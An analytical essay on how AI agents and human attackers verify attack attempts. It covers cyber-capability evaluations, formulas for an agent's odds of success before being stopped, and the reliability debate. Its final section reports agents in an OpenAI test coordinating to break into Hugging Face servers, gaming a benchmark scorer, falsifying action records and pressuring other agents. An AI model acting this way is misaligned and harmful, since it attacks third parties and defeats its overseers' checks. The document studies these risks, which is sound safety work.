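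According to a security vendor's study reported in Security Today (2026), an attacker has a clear "win state", such as full control of a machine, while a defender has to reason from partial evidence without knowing how many malicious events there were. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, found on average 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker activity. An attacker who needs to stay hidden has a similar problem, because he has to guess what the defenders know.

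### Finding a flaw and exploiting a named one

An agent gets much clearer feedback when exploiting a software flaw than when finding one. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the two tasks separately on 25 real open-source systems. These contained 40 known flaws, for which organisations had paid outside researchers rewards of $10 to $30,485.

In the Detect task, the agent gets the code and access to any servers and databases the system uses, with logins where needed. It has to find a flaw and write a program that demonstrates it. In the Exploit task, the agent also gets a description of a specific flaw and the test its program has to pass. In a third task, Patch, the agent has to repair a flaw.

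One of the systems, a platform called Lunary, let any user delete another user's project because the code never checked for permission. In the Exploit task, the researchers told the agent which project had to disappear from the database, so it knew what counted as success. In the Detect task, they did not tell it that the problem was deleting projects.

An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet did find this flaw after the researchers told it the flaw's category and the title of the original report. Its program logged in as two users, used one login to delete the other's project, and requested the list of projects again to confirm that the project was gone. The list could not show that the deletion was a flaw, because another system might allow an administrator to delete a colleague's project. To recognize the flaw, the agent has to know or guess what the designers meant to allow.

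Zhang and colleagues solved this problem for the evaluator by comparing versions of the system. A valid program should succeed on the flawed version and fail on one where the flaw is fixed. The evaluator runs each submission against a repaired version for every known flaw, and accepts it if at least one repair stops it. It also accepts a submission that breaks a basic condition, for example by making the server unavailable. The agent has neither the repaired versions nor the list of conditions, so it can't run the test that determines its score.

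The evaluator can miss a flaw that nobody had listed. An agent's program that exploited such a flaw would still work on all the repaired versions, so the evaluator would count it as a failure unless it also broke a basic condition. A low Detect score may therefore leave out some real discoveries.

Eight agents each had up to three attempts at every task, with one submission per attempt. Their scores ranged from 0% to 12.5% on Detect and from 32.5% to 67.5% on Exploit. An agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded on 55% of the Exploit tasks and none of the Detect tasks.

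Clearer feedback explains only part of this gap, because the agent also learns where to look from the description of the flaw. When Zhang and colleagues named only the general category of the flaw, the total rewards the agents would have earned on Detect rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Fewer than 1,000 such categories exist, so the researchers suggest that more computing could achieve something similar. An agent could try one category after another, but it would then need to recognise which of its attempts had found a real flaw.

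These scores come from models of early 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones. In April 2026, VentureBeat reported scores on CyberGym, a different benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws, which makes it more like the Exploit task than Detect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month and gave only to selected partners, scored 83.1%. For unspecified flaws, the best newer evidence comes from software that people use.

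### How a crash sorts the reports

When Sean Heelan tested o3 on Linux code, the model raised many false alarms. It could read the code but not run it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, let a model do both. They placed a piece of software and its code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model would read the code, identify a possible flaw, run the software to test it, and repeat this until it had a working demonstration or gave up.

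The researchers concentrated on memory errors, partly because they are easy to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer monitors a running program and stops it with an error message if it accesses memory it shouldn't. In several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, the researchers had not yet seen a false positive. They also report that Opus 4.6 had earlier produced 112 bug reports for Firefox, all of them real.

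Carlini and colleagues' search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows how well this works when success is rare. About 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which had been in the code for 27 years. The run that found it cost under $50. As they point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. But a crash shows afterwards which run succeeded, and neither a person nor the model needs good judgement to notice a crash.

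Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May 2026, gives the developer's side. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had tried using older models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 to read its code for flaws, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. Its new system asks an agent not just to report a bug but to build a test case that triggers it. In outline, it works as follows:

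1. Mozilla's staff and automated signals pick out parts of the code that seem worth searching.
2. Many agents work in parallel on separate virtual machines, each on one file. The prompt asserts that the file contains a bug.
3. Each agent writes test cases and runs them, and drops any suspicion that it can't reproduce.
4. The rest of the system removes duplicates and passes the findings on to engineers, who assess and fix them.

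Telling a model that a file contains a bug, whether or not it does, would normally encourage false reports, but it does little harm here because a false report has no working test case. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in a single version of Firefox, and rated 180 of them high severity. In April 2026, Mozilla released 423 security fixes from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

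Mozilla doesn't publish how many suspicions the agents dropped, so outsiders can't calculate t and f for its system. When few reports are real, false acceptances do the most damage, so a test case can be very useful even if it misses some real flaws.

The result also depends on rules about what the agent may change. Firefox runs web pages in a confined process, and some of Mozilla's agents looked for ways to break out of it. They were allowed to change Firefox's code, but only the code that runs inside the confined process, because a real attacker might already control that part. Without this restriction, an agent could appear to succeed by weakening the barrier it was supposed to break. An agent working alone would have to set and follow such rules itself.

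### From a crash to an exploit

A confirmed crash shows that a bug is real, but not that it is a security flaw. Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to send all its crashing test cases in bulk, including those Anthropic wasn't sure affected security. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 of the bugs, of which only 22, about a fifth, were security flaws. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high severity.

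Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment, so the share of confirmed flaws that lead to the goal, g in the earlier formula, depends heavily on the model. Mozilla notes that even a serious flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker generally has to combine several to get past its layers of defence.

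These results also reverse the pattern in BountyBench, where agents did much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But exploiting a flaw in BountyBench meant demonstrating one that someone had described to the agent, while in the Firefox experiment it meant turning a memory error into control over the program. Memory errors were also easier to confirm than missing permissions, because the crash showed that the agent had found one.

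Many flaws don't cause a crash. Some make a program return a wrong result, and then the agent needs a statement of what the right result would be. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes these statements for software used to build neural networks. The statements can be wrong or too general, which leads to false alarms. The researchers therefore added another round of checks, in which a model compares records of what the program did with criteria taken from an earlier bug report. This gives the model more information, but the result still depends on its judgement.

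Models may be reasonably good at one such judgement, rating how serious a flaw is. Experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic sent the experts the flaws it considered most severe, and high agreement would be easy to reach if most of the 198 had the same rating. The figure also doesn't show how many serious flaws the model had wrongly dismissed.

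Other companies have adopted similar rules. Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop* describes a search of open-source code in which a finding counted only if it caused a crash under AddressSanitizer and a second copy of the model reproduced it in a clean environment. Seventeen previously unreported bugs passed. The second copy would probably share many of the first one's misjudgements, but that matters much less when it has to repeat a crash than when it has to give an opinion.

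### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

A network attack involves many steps, and most of them give clear feedback. For example, the attacker can tell whether a password worked or whether they gained access to a machine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether agents can complete such an attack. It takes 32 steps, from initial exploration of the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete them.

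In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete successes. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found that the early version was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the later one was much stronger.

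With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could be due to chance. The first result is consistent with true success rates from about 7% to 65%, and the second with rates from about 26% to 88%. The completion of the second network makes a real improvement more likely.

These results are hard to explain unless the agents could usually tell whether a step had worked. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 50% chance of success on each try at a step. With one try per step and no feedback, it would complete all 32 steps in about one in four billion runs. With five tries per step and the weak check from the earlier calculations, it would do so in about one in 150,000. With five tries and perfect feedback, it would finish 36% of the time, close to what Mythos Preview did in April. The real agents may have had higher success rates and fewer retries, and AISI doesn't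 report either. But over 32 steps, even a good agent would need to notice most of its failures to finish that often.

Progress can also carry over from one attempt to another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by using what a different model had already achieved on the same target. If nobody repairs the damage to the target, later attempts start from a better position than earlier ones.

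In the simulated networks, it was possible to confirm that a step had worked, but not whether a defended company would have blocked it. AISI's networks were small and had no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The evaluators had also given the agents access to the network and told them to attack it. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

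In effect, the tests combined the first row of the table with the last and scored only the first. An agent that tries five passwords quickly learns which one works, but on a real network the four failures might also alert defenders and prompt a response. RAND recommends that evaluations include active defenders, and AISI plans to add them. Until those results are available, the score of 6 out of 10 shows what an agent can do when failed attempts have no consequences.

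### Where a person's help still counts

When an agent can run the software or a faithful copy of it, a person adds little by choosing among its attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. The engineers didn't need to sort good attempts from bad. This also helps an untrained misuser, who would otherwise lack the expertise to do so. The misuser and the misaligned agent can then identify a success equally well because both can use the same check, and neither becomes less dangerous.

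The agent still needs somewhere to run the check, and in the examples above people provided it. Mozilla built its system on its existing testing infrastructure, and its engineers adjusted the system repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues spent up to tens of hours of manual work on each system or task they added. Today's agents could probably do much of this themselves for open-source software, which anyone can download. Copying a system that exists only inside one company would be much harder. The live target may then be the only place to run the check, and some agents in 2026 misjudged even whether their targets were real.

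People keep more of their advantage in laboratory biology, where they have hands and instruments. This advantage comes more from access than from judgement, so an agent that could pay someone to run its tests would gain much of it. In persuasion, people have a small advantage when the goal is to get a payment and a larger one when it is to change someone's mind lastingly, though even people find that hard to confirm. When the goal is to stay hidden, a person with only the live target gets as little feedback as the agent, but a person with a copy of the defences can test the attempt on it first.

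Successes may not stay rare for long on tasks with fast and accurate feedback. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and was also the first model to take over AISI's simulated network completely. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic didn't train the model specifically for this, and that the skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That fits the law only loosely, although coding is relatively easy to check. If the trend continues, agents will succeed at such tasks too often for the choice among attempts to matter much. Successes would then stay rare mostly on tasks with slow or ambiguous feedback, where an agent benefits most from a person who can tell which attempt worked.

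## What a wrong choice costs the operator and the agent

How good a selector has to be depends on what happens after a failure. When the criminal picks a program that doesn't work, he deletes it and tries the next one, but if an agent runs such a program against a live server, defenders may notice and the agent may not get another try.

### Choosing an output and choosing an action

A person choosing among finished outputs can change their mind, because the other outputs are still there. An agent acting in the world may not get another try. If failures do no harm and nobody notices them, the agent can act on every attempt without selecting among them, because the successful ones will work anyway. If one failure ends the effort, the agent has to check its attempts before acting, and its chance of success is the precision of that check.

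In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for ordinary work. A programmer reviews a coding assistant's output before it takes effect, so a mistake does little harm. When a customer-service agent issues refunds, nobody reviews them before they reach the customer's account. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, they write, but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The same reasoning applies to harmful aims. An operator who reviews programs before using them can work with a much less reliable model than an agent would need if it acted on the first program it wrote.

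### The chance of succeeding before being stopped

Most targets lie between these extremes. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the effort, for example because defenders close the way in or somebody shuts the agent down. An attempt can then have three results. It succeeds, with probability p. It fails and ends the effort, with probability (1 − p)d. Or it fails and the agent can try again. Only the first two settle the matter, so the probability of succeeding before being stopped is

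p / (p + (1 − p)d).

For the model with the 1% success rate, when d is 10%, the chance of getting in before being stopped is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or 9%. The agent makes about nine attempts on average before it gets in or is stopped.

An agent can also screen its attempts and act only on those that pass. Precision then takes the place of p, and the odds of success become

p/(1 − p) × t/f × 1/d.

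A target that tolerates nine in ten failures improves the odds tenfold, as much as a check that is ten times as likely to pass a success as a failure. A forgiving target and good judgement can therefore each make up for the lack of the other.

| Chance that a failure ends the effort (d) | No check | Passes 90% of successes, 40% of failures | Passes 90% of successes, 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
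| 100% | 1% | 2.2% | 48% |
| 10% | 9% | 18.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 50% | 69% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 96% | 99.9% |

The stricter check adds about 81 percentage points when d is 10%, but only nine when d is 0.1%, because the agent can then find the working program by trying programs on the target before anyone reacts. When d is 10%, an agent using the stricter check would write about 100 programs on average and run fewer than two against the server. With the weak check, it would write about 21 and run about eight.

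### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of independent attempts with the same p, a constant d, and screening that uses no resources.

A limit on the number of attempts matters mainly when a failed attempt is unlikely to get the agent stopped. With at most k attempts and no check, the probability above is multiplied by 1 − ((1 − p)(1 − d))^k. For 100 attempts and a d of 10%, this changes almost nothing, because the agent has nearly always succeeded or been stopped before the attempts run out. At a d of 0.1%, it lowers the chance of success from 91% to 61%.

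Some targets may also be impossible for the agent, which sets a minimum failure rate, according to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026). If the average p of 1% comes from two equal groups of servers, one with a p of 2% and the other with a p of zero, the agent's chance of success on a randomly chosen server falls from 91% to 48% at a d of 0.1%. At a d of 10%, it falls only from 9% to 8.5%, because the agent rarely lasts long enough for the difference to show.

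Variation in d can matter even more, and it helps the agent. If each failure had a 50% chance of ending the effort on every server, an agent without a check would get in 2% of the time. But if half of the servers ended the effort at the first failure and the other half never reacted, the average d would still be 50%, and the agent would get into a randomly chosen server about half the time. A defender who knows only an organisation's average rate of catching failed attacks can therefore badly underestimate the risk from unmonitored systems.

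In practice, both p and d will change over successive attempts. A failed attempt may raise p by teaching the agent something, or lower it by leading the defenders to repair the flaw. Several small failures may together raise an alarm when one alone would not.

The agent also has to decide whether to try at all, which requires an estimate of p. Agents tend to greatly overestimate their chance of success. If d is 10% and the true p is 1%, an agent that believed its p was 50% would expect to succeed 91% of the time, but its real chance would be 9%. If it cares about not being stopped, this overconfidence would lead it to act too early.

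### Private and exposed failures

An operator can run an open-weight model (one its developer has published for anyone to download) on his own computer and test its programs on his own copy of the server. He can then fail as often as he likes without anyone knowing, and d applies only when he tries a program on the real target.

The company that runs a hosted model receives every request, so it can notice misuse, as Anthropic did with the GTG-1002 group, and ban the user. Screening therefore adds risk, because every attempt the model writes could get him banned, even one he tests at home and throws away. Let e be the chance that writing an attempt gets him banned before he can use it. When d is 10%, raising e from 0 to 1% lowers his chance of success from 90% to 45% with the stricter check, but only from 9.2% to 8.4% with no check. The drop is larger with the stricter check because he needs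 many attempts before one passes.

The agent inside a monitored company may be exposed both by what it writes, which its developer or employer may read, and by what it runs, which the server's logs record. If it has somewhere to test its programs, its failures no longer reach the real server, but the company can also inspect any test machine it owns. An agent can therefore have the same way to check its programs as the criminal and still risk more with each failure.

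Catching one copy of an agent can also stop all the others, while catching one criminal may stop only that person. If 100 criminals work separately, each with a 9% chance of success, and a ban on one doesn't affect the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.9%. If 100 copies of an agent work in the same company, and it shuts them all down when it catches one, they share a single d. Their combined chance of getting in before being stopped is still 9%, the same as if one copy had made all the attempts. This assumes that the company recognises the failure as a sign of misalignment and not an ordinary bug, and that it acts before another copy succeeds. Copies that work for many different companies would be more like the criminals, unless word of the first incident spreads quickly.

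### Barak and Karnofsky on the price of reliability

An agent needs to be reliable when only a few failures are tolerable, and people disagree about how much extra computation that would take. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who later also worked at OpenAI, debated this in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in the comments on Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023).

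Barak noted that AI systems made mistakes even at the tasks people had built them for. GPT-4 still made errors in multiplication, and going from 95% reliability to 99% and then 99.9% took enormous effort, which was partly why self-driving cars weren't in general use. So he saw no reason to expect such systems to be nearly perfect at deceiving people.

Barak then compared them with randomised algorithms, which use chance in their calculations. If such an algorithm is right at least two-thirds of the time, running it k times and taking the most common answer makes the error probability fall exponentially with k, so reaching an error rate of δ takes only about log(1/δ) runs. But when developers use k times as much computation on a neural network, its error falls only as k^(−α), with α below 1. He expected AI systems to do things ten or 100 times as impressive before they reached 99.9% on what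 they could already do.

The two laws require very different amounts of computation. A method that is right two-thirds of the time and has only one possible wrong answer can reach 99.9% accuracy with about 30 independent votes on average, and 99.99% with about 12 more. Under a power law with an α of 0.5, that last tenfold reduction in error would take 100 times as much computation.

Karnofsky agreed that the systems of 2023 were unreliable but disagreed that they had to become reliable in Barak's sense. He argued that people are unreliable too, and make up for it by consulting each other, following procedures and taking more care when the stakes are high. An AI system could likewise judge how sure it was of each thought, put more effort into those that were both uncertain and important, and set up ways to catch its errors.

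Barak accepted that systems would learn to vary their effort, and noted that ChatGPT at the time put as much effort into a joke as into medical advice. However, he knew of no way to get the logarithmic overhead by using more computation on each answer, and added that the extra effort might be observable. Karnofsky doubted that the overhead would be large, partly because an agent doesn't need to be perfect if people blame its odd behaviour on bugs. In the formula, ambiguous failures lower d, so the agent can succeed with a lower p.

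Later evidence mostly supports Barak's view that unaided models become reliable slowly. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, and ran each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably with newer models, but the study's combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

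These results don't test Karnofsky's main claim, though. The researchers used one standard set-up per benchmark, without layers of checking around the agent, and Karnofsky had conceded that unaided reliability might stay low. Their measure of consistency is also a poor guide to rare successes. It averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task, so an agent that succeeds 1% of the time on each task scores 0.96 out of 1 because it fails almost every time.

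There is stronger evidence for Karnofsky in a system called MAKER, which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built at the company Cognizant. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had managed only five or six disks with any reliability. MAKER works as follows:

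1. It gives each move to a separate call to a model, which sees only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy.
2. It discards answers that are too long or wrongly formatted, since these are signs that the model has become confused.
3. It keeps asking for answers until one is three votes ahead of every other, and then makes that move.

Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, the system made every move correctly. If a single answer is right with probability p and has only one wrong rival, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

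1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At an error rate of one in 1,000 per answer, a margin of two votes would give about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a margin of three would give 99.9%. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. In 2023, Barak could see no way to achieve this logarithmic growth.

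But MAKER needs conditions that many tasks don't meet. Someone has to divide the task into small steps. The right answer to each step must be more common than any wrong one, and the errors must be largely independent. Even in the puzzle, the errors were not entirely independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues also told the models which strategy to follow, so the experiment didn't test whether the models could find one.

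How much this would help an agent with a 1% success rate depends on where its failures come from. If the task has 12 steps and the agent gets each right 68% of the time, it finishes about 1% of its attempts. Voting on each step with a margin of ten would raise its chance of finishing to over 99%, and would take about as much work as 28 full attempts. If the agent instead does 11 steps perfectly and gets the last right 1% of the time, voting would nearly always pick a wrong answer for that last step. Barak's example also relies on the right answer being the most common one, since his algorithm is right two-thirds of the time to begin with. The agent can also vote before it acts, so voting needn't expose any failures, though matching answers are much easier to count for moves in a puzzle than for programs.

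Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that both of Barak's laws can hold at once. They reanalysed repeated attempts at 128 maths problems and found that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, while the few hardest problems made the average fall slowly, as Meir and colleagues describe. Slow average progress therefore doesn't rule out fast progress on a particular task. This may not explain the scaling laws Barak had in mind, which describe larger models and longer training rather than repeated attempts. The exponential gain is also in coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, so benefiting from it depends on somebody recognising the success.

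Models now vary their effort, as both men expected. Rabanser and colleagues saw Gemini and many Claude models take more actions on harder tasks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), on which Barak was a joint first author, found that letting OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer often reduced their failures under attack towards zero where the rules were unambiguous, but not where the rules were open to interpretation. This is some evidence against his earlier pessimism, at least for tasks with clear right answers.

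Karnofsky's case is weakest in assuming that the agent can tell where the extra effort should go. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which an agent needs to find its doubtful steps, improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Checking by other agents has a similar limit. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses error-correcting code theory to show how agents that verify each other's claims can reach very low error rates, but its model assumes that each verification is sound. The model excludes ordinary debate between language models, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

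Karnofsky was right that unreliable parts can make a reliable whole, but as Barak argued, this generally takes a lot of work. It takes little work when the steps are small, usually right and easy to compare. A rare success that depends on one difficult insight has none of these advantages, so the agent still needs a good check or a target that tolerates errors.

### When price is the limit

A human attacker whose failures are private doesn't need reliability, but the price may stop him. Irregular measures this price as the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. OpenAI has already reported GPT-5.2's average cost per success on Irregular's challenges. Irregular sells evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in their adopting this new measure, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that interest because it takes only a division.

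The cost of a successful run understates what an attacker pays to succeed, because he also pays for the failed runs. In Irregular's example of an attack that moved through a network, a successful run cost $7.15, but the average run cost $40.18 because failed runs continued until they reached a limit of 1,000 steps. At a 4.16% success rate, the attacker pays for about 23 failures per success, which brings the total to $965. That is too much if breaking in is worth $500 to him, but not if it is worth $5,000.

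These prices are rough. The published figures fit one success in 24 runs for the network attack and one in 59 for the cryptographic challenge, though Irregular doesn't give the counts. The stated price of a success on the cryptographic challenge is $224, but if there was only one, the true price could plausibly be anything from about $40 to $9,000. Irregular also warns that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and that skilled attackers with their own tools may pay less than its tests suggest, while unskilled ones may pay more.

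If a model never succeeds, the measure gives no price, and the important figure is how much the testers spent before giving up. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of computing with one that the testers abandoned after $2. The $10,000 failure suggests a real limit to the model's ability, while the $2 failure provides almost no evidence about what an attacker with a few hundred dollars could do.

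Irregular restricts its argument to attackers with modest resources who can try many targets, repeat their attempts and shrug off failures. For a state attacking one well-defended system, it considers a high chance of success within a few attempts more important than the price. The two cases can be put in one formula. If each attempt costs a, being stopped costs L, and the attacker can start again afterwards, then

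cost per success = (a + (1 − p)dL) / p.

If each attempt costs $1 and 1% succeed, a success costs $100. If one failure in ten also gets the operator stopped and costs him $1,000, the cost of a success rises to $10,000. The price of computing then hardly matters, and he would gain more from a better check than from a cheaper model.

A misaligned agent spends its owner's computing budget, so the price of an attempt limits it only if the budget runs out or the owner questions the bill. Its main loss from a wrong choice is L. If its developer would shut it down or retrain it the first time it is discovered, it can't take that loss and try again, so the expected cost per success is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

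## What the 2026 incidents show about agents choosing without people

In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, several hundred AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do it or sorted their successful attempts from the failures, so the incident offers a rare look at how agents find out for themselves which attempts worked.

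*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had sent each other. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

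### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent got a piece of software with a specified flaw and had to exploit that flaw to obtain a "flag", data that proves the break-in. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

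Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes to keep them apart. But they all installed software through the same internal service, where some noticed traces of the others. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave short messages there, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

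Agents with impossible tasks could pass only by cheating. They had to get into off-limits systems and get the test's automatic scorer to accept what they submitted. They could see at once whether they had got into a system, but not whether the scorer would accept a submission.

### Break-ins that confirmed themselves

On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. It checked that they worked and told the other agents. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server reveal its files. According to OpenAI's timeline, the server revealed them three minutes after the upload, and credentials from the server were on the message board 26 minutes after that.

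A second agent reproduced the result and posted its version. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work and joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, participation among agents on the board rose that day from about 20% to over 90%. In the afternoon, another agent got a server to run commands, and an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated this on a different server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrative control over several groups of servers.

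In this part of the attack, reproduction was an almost perfect check, because a false claim to have broken in would have failed as soon as another agent tried the same thing. One reproduction was therefore nearly enough. The next few hundred gave the group more agents to work with but little more evidence, and a human selector would have added very little.

The agents could see their failures just as easily, but not the causes. When Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, some saw that their credentials no longer worked. One got a different error message and, unable to tell a defender's response from a technical fault, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

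The agents could also fail many times without being stopped. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Staff traced it to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, which were already using the shared service as a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the service broke down on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing. It didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. So d, the chance that a failure ends the effort, must have been low for most of this time, and the agents could learn by trial and error.

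### A scorer that the agents couldn't see

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the correct flag for any task. One agent extracted the real flag from its target and confirmed that the calculated flag matched, so the group could now cheat on the whole test.

The agents didn't trust the cheat, however. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a model would read each agent's transcript and reject any flag obtained without the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had set up no such check, and that the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the calculated flags.

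Here the agents had a success and set it aside, which is a false rejection. In the studies of self-verification, agents mostly made the opposite error of accepting failures as successes. Agents can usually recover from a false rejection by trying again, but that doesn't help when they reject every success of the same kind for the same reason.

They spent days acting on this belief. Some built modified versions of the target programs that could be exploited through the specified flaw, and tried to get these loaded in place of the originals. Others learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. A third group looked for ways to study or tamper with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe that these projects accounted for most of the activity on the board between the evening of July 9 and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew out of these projects, because the agents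 hoped to find files there that would show how the scorer worked.

The belief also changed how the agents valued their own runs. An agent that had seen its calculated flag considered itself "poisoned", because it expected the supposed reader to find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.

An agent could have tested the belief by submitting a calculated flag, but it would not have learned the result, because agents stopped running once they submitted. Some agents may have passed this way without the others finding out. Wijk and colleagues didn't closely examine what the agents finally submitted.

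A person running the agents would have had access to their scores. One passing score for a calculated flag would have shown that the feared check didn't exist or didn't work. Noticing this would have required no expertise, only being there after the attempt ended. A person without access to the scores would have known no more about the check than the agents did.

### Agents that risked their own runs

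The message board partly solved this problem by letting an agent that was about to stop pass information to others that were still running. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program, a "trip-wire", that would post to the board when something read the flag file after submission. The agent would never see the message, and a faulty trip-wire could make the scoring fail.

Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on July 9, and a few of their trip-wires detected the scorer running. On July 11, after a dozen or more agents had offered suggestions and code, a volunteer's trip-wire captured the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agents also hoped to learn whether a submission had passed, but Wijk and colleagues describe no trip-wire that showed this, and they couldn't determine how the last and most ambitious attempt went.

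Even a working trip-wire on the agent's own machine was poorly suited to the most important question, which was whether a model was reading the transcripts. Such a model would presumably read them on another machine, so the trip-wire would not go off whether or not the model existed.

Other experiments were riskier. To test whether a modified target would load, an agent had to bring down its original target, which it could not restore. Coordinating agents looked for volunteers that had little budget left or believed they were poisoned, and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer tried to delay by two hours, then appears to have gone ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise.

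A lone agent has little reason to try an experiment that ends its own run, since it won't be there to use the result, but a group can gain from one. Suppose a volunteer with a 1% chance of success tries an experiment that is certain to end its run, and the result raises the chances of 700 other agents by a tenth of a percentage point each. The group gives up 0.01 expected successes and gains 0.7.

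This works only if the result reaches the others and the volunteer cares whether they succeed. Many of the agents seemed to care. They wrote of helping their "peers" or the "collective", and Wijk and colleagues noticed no attempts to free-ride on the others' work. But the agent that had invented the trip-wire removed its own a few minutes before submitting, because it judged that what the group would learn didn't justify the risk to its task.

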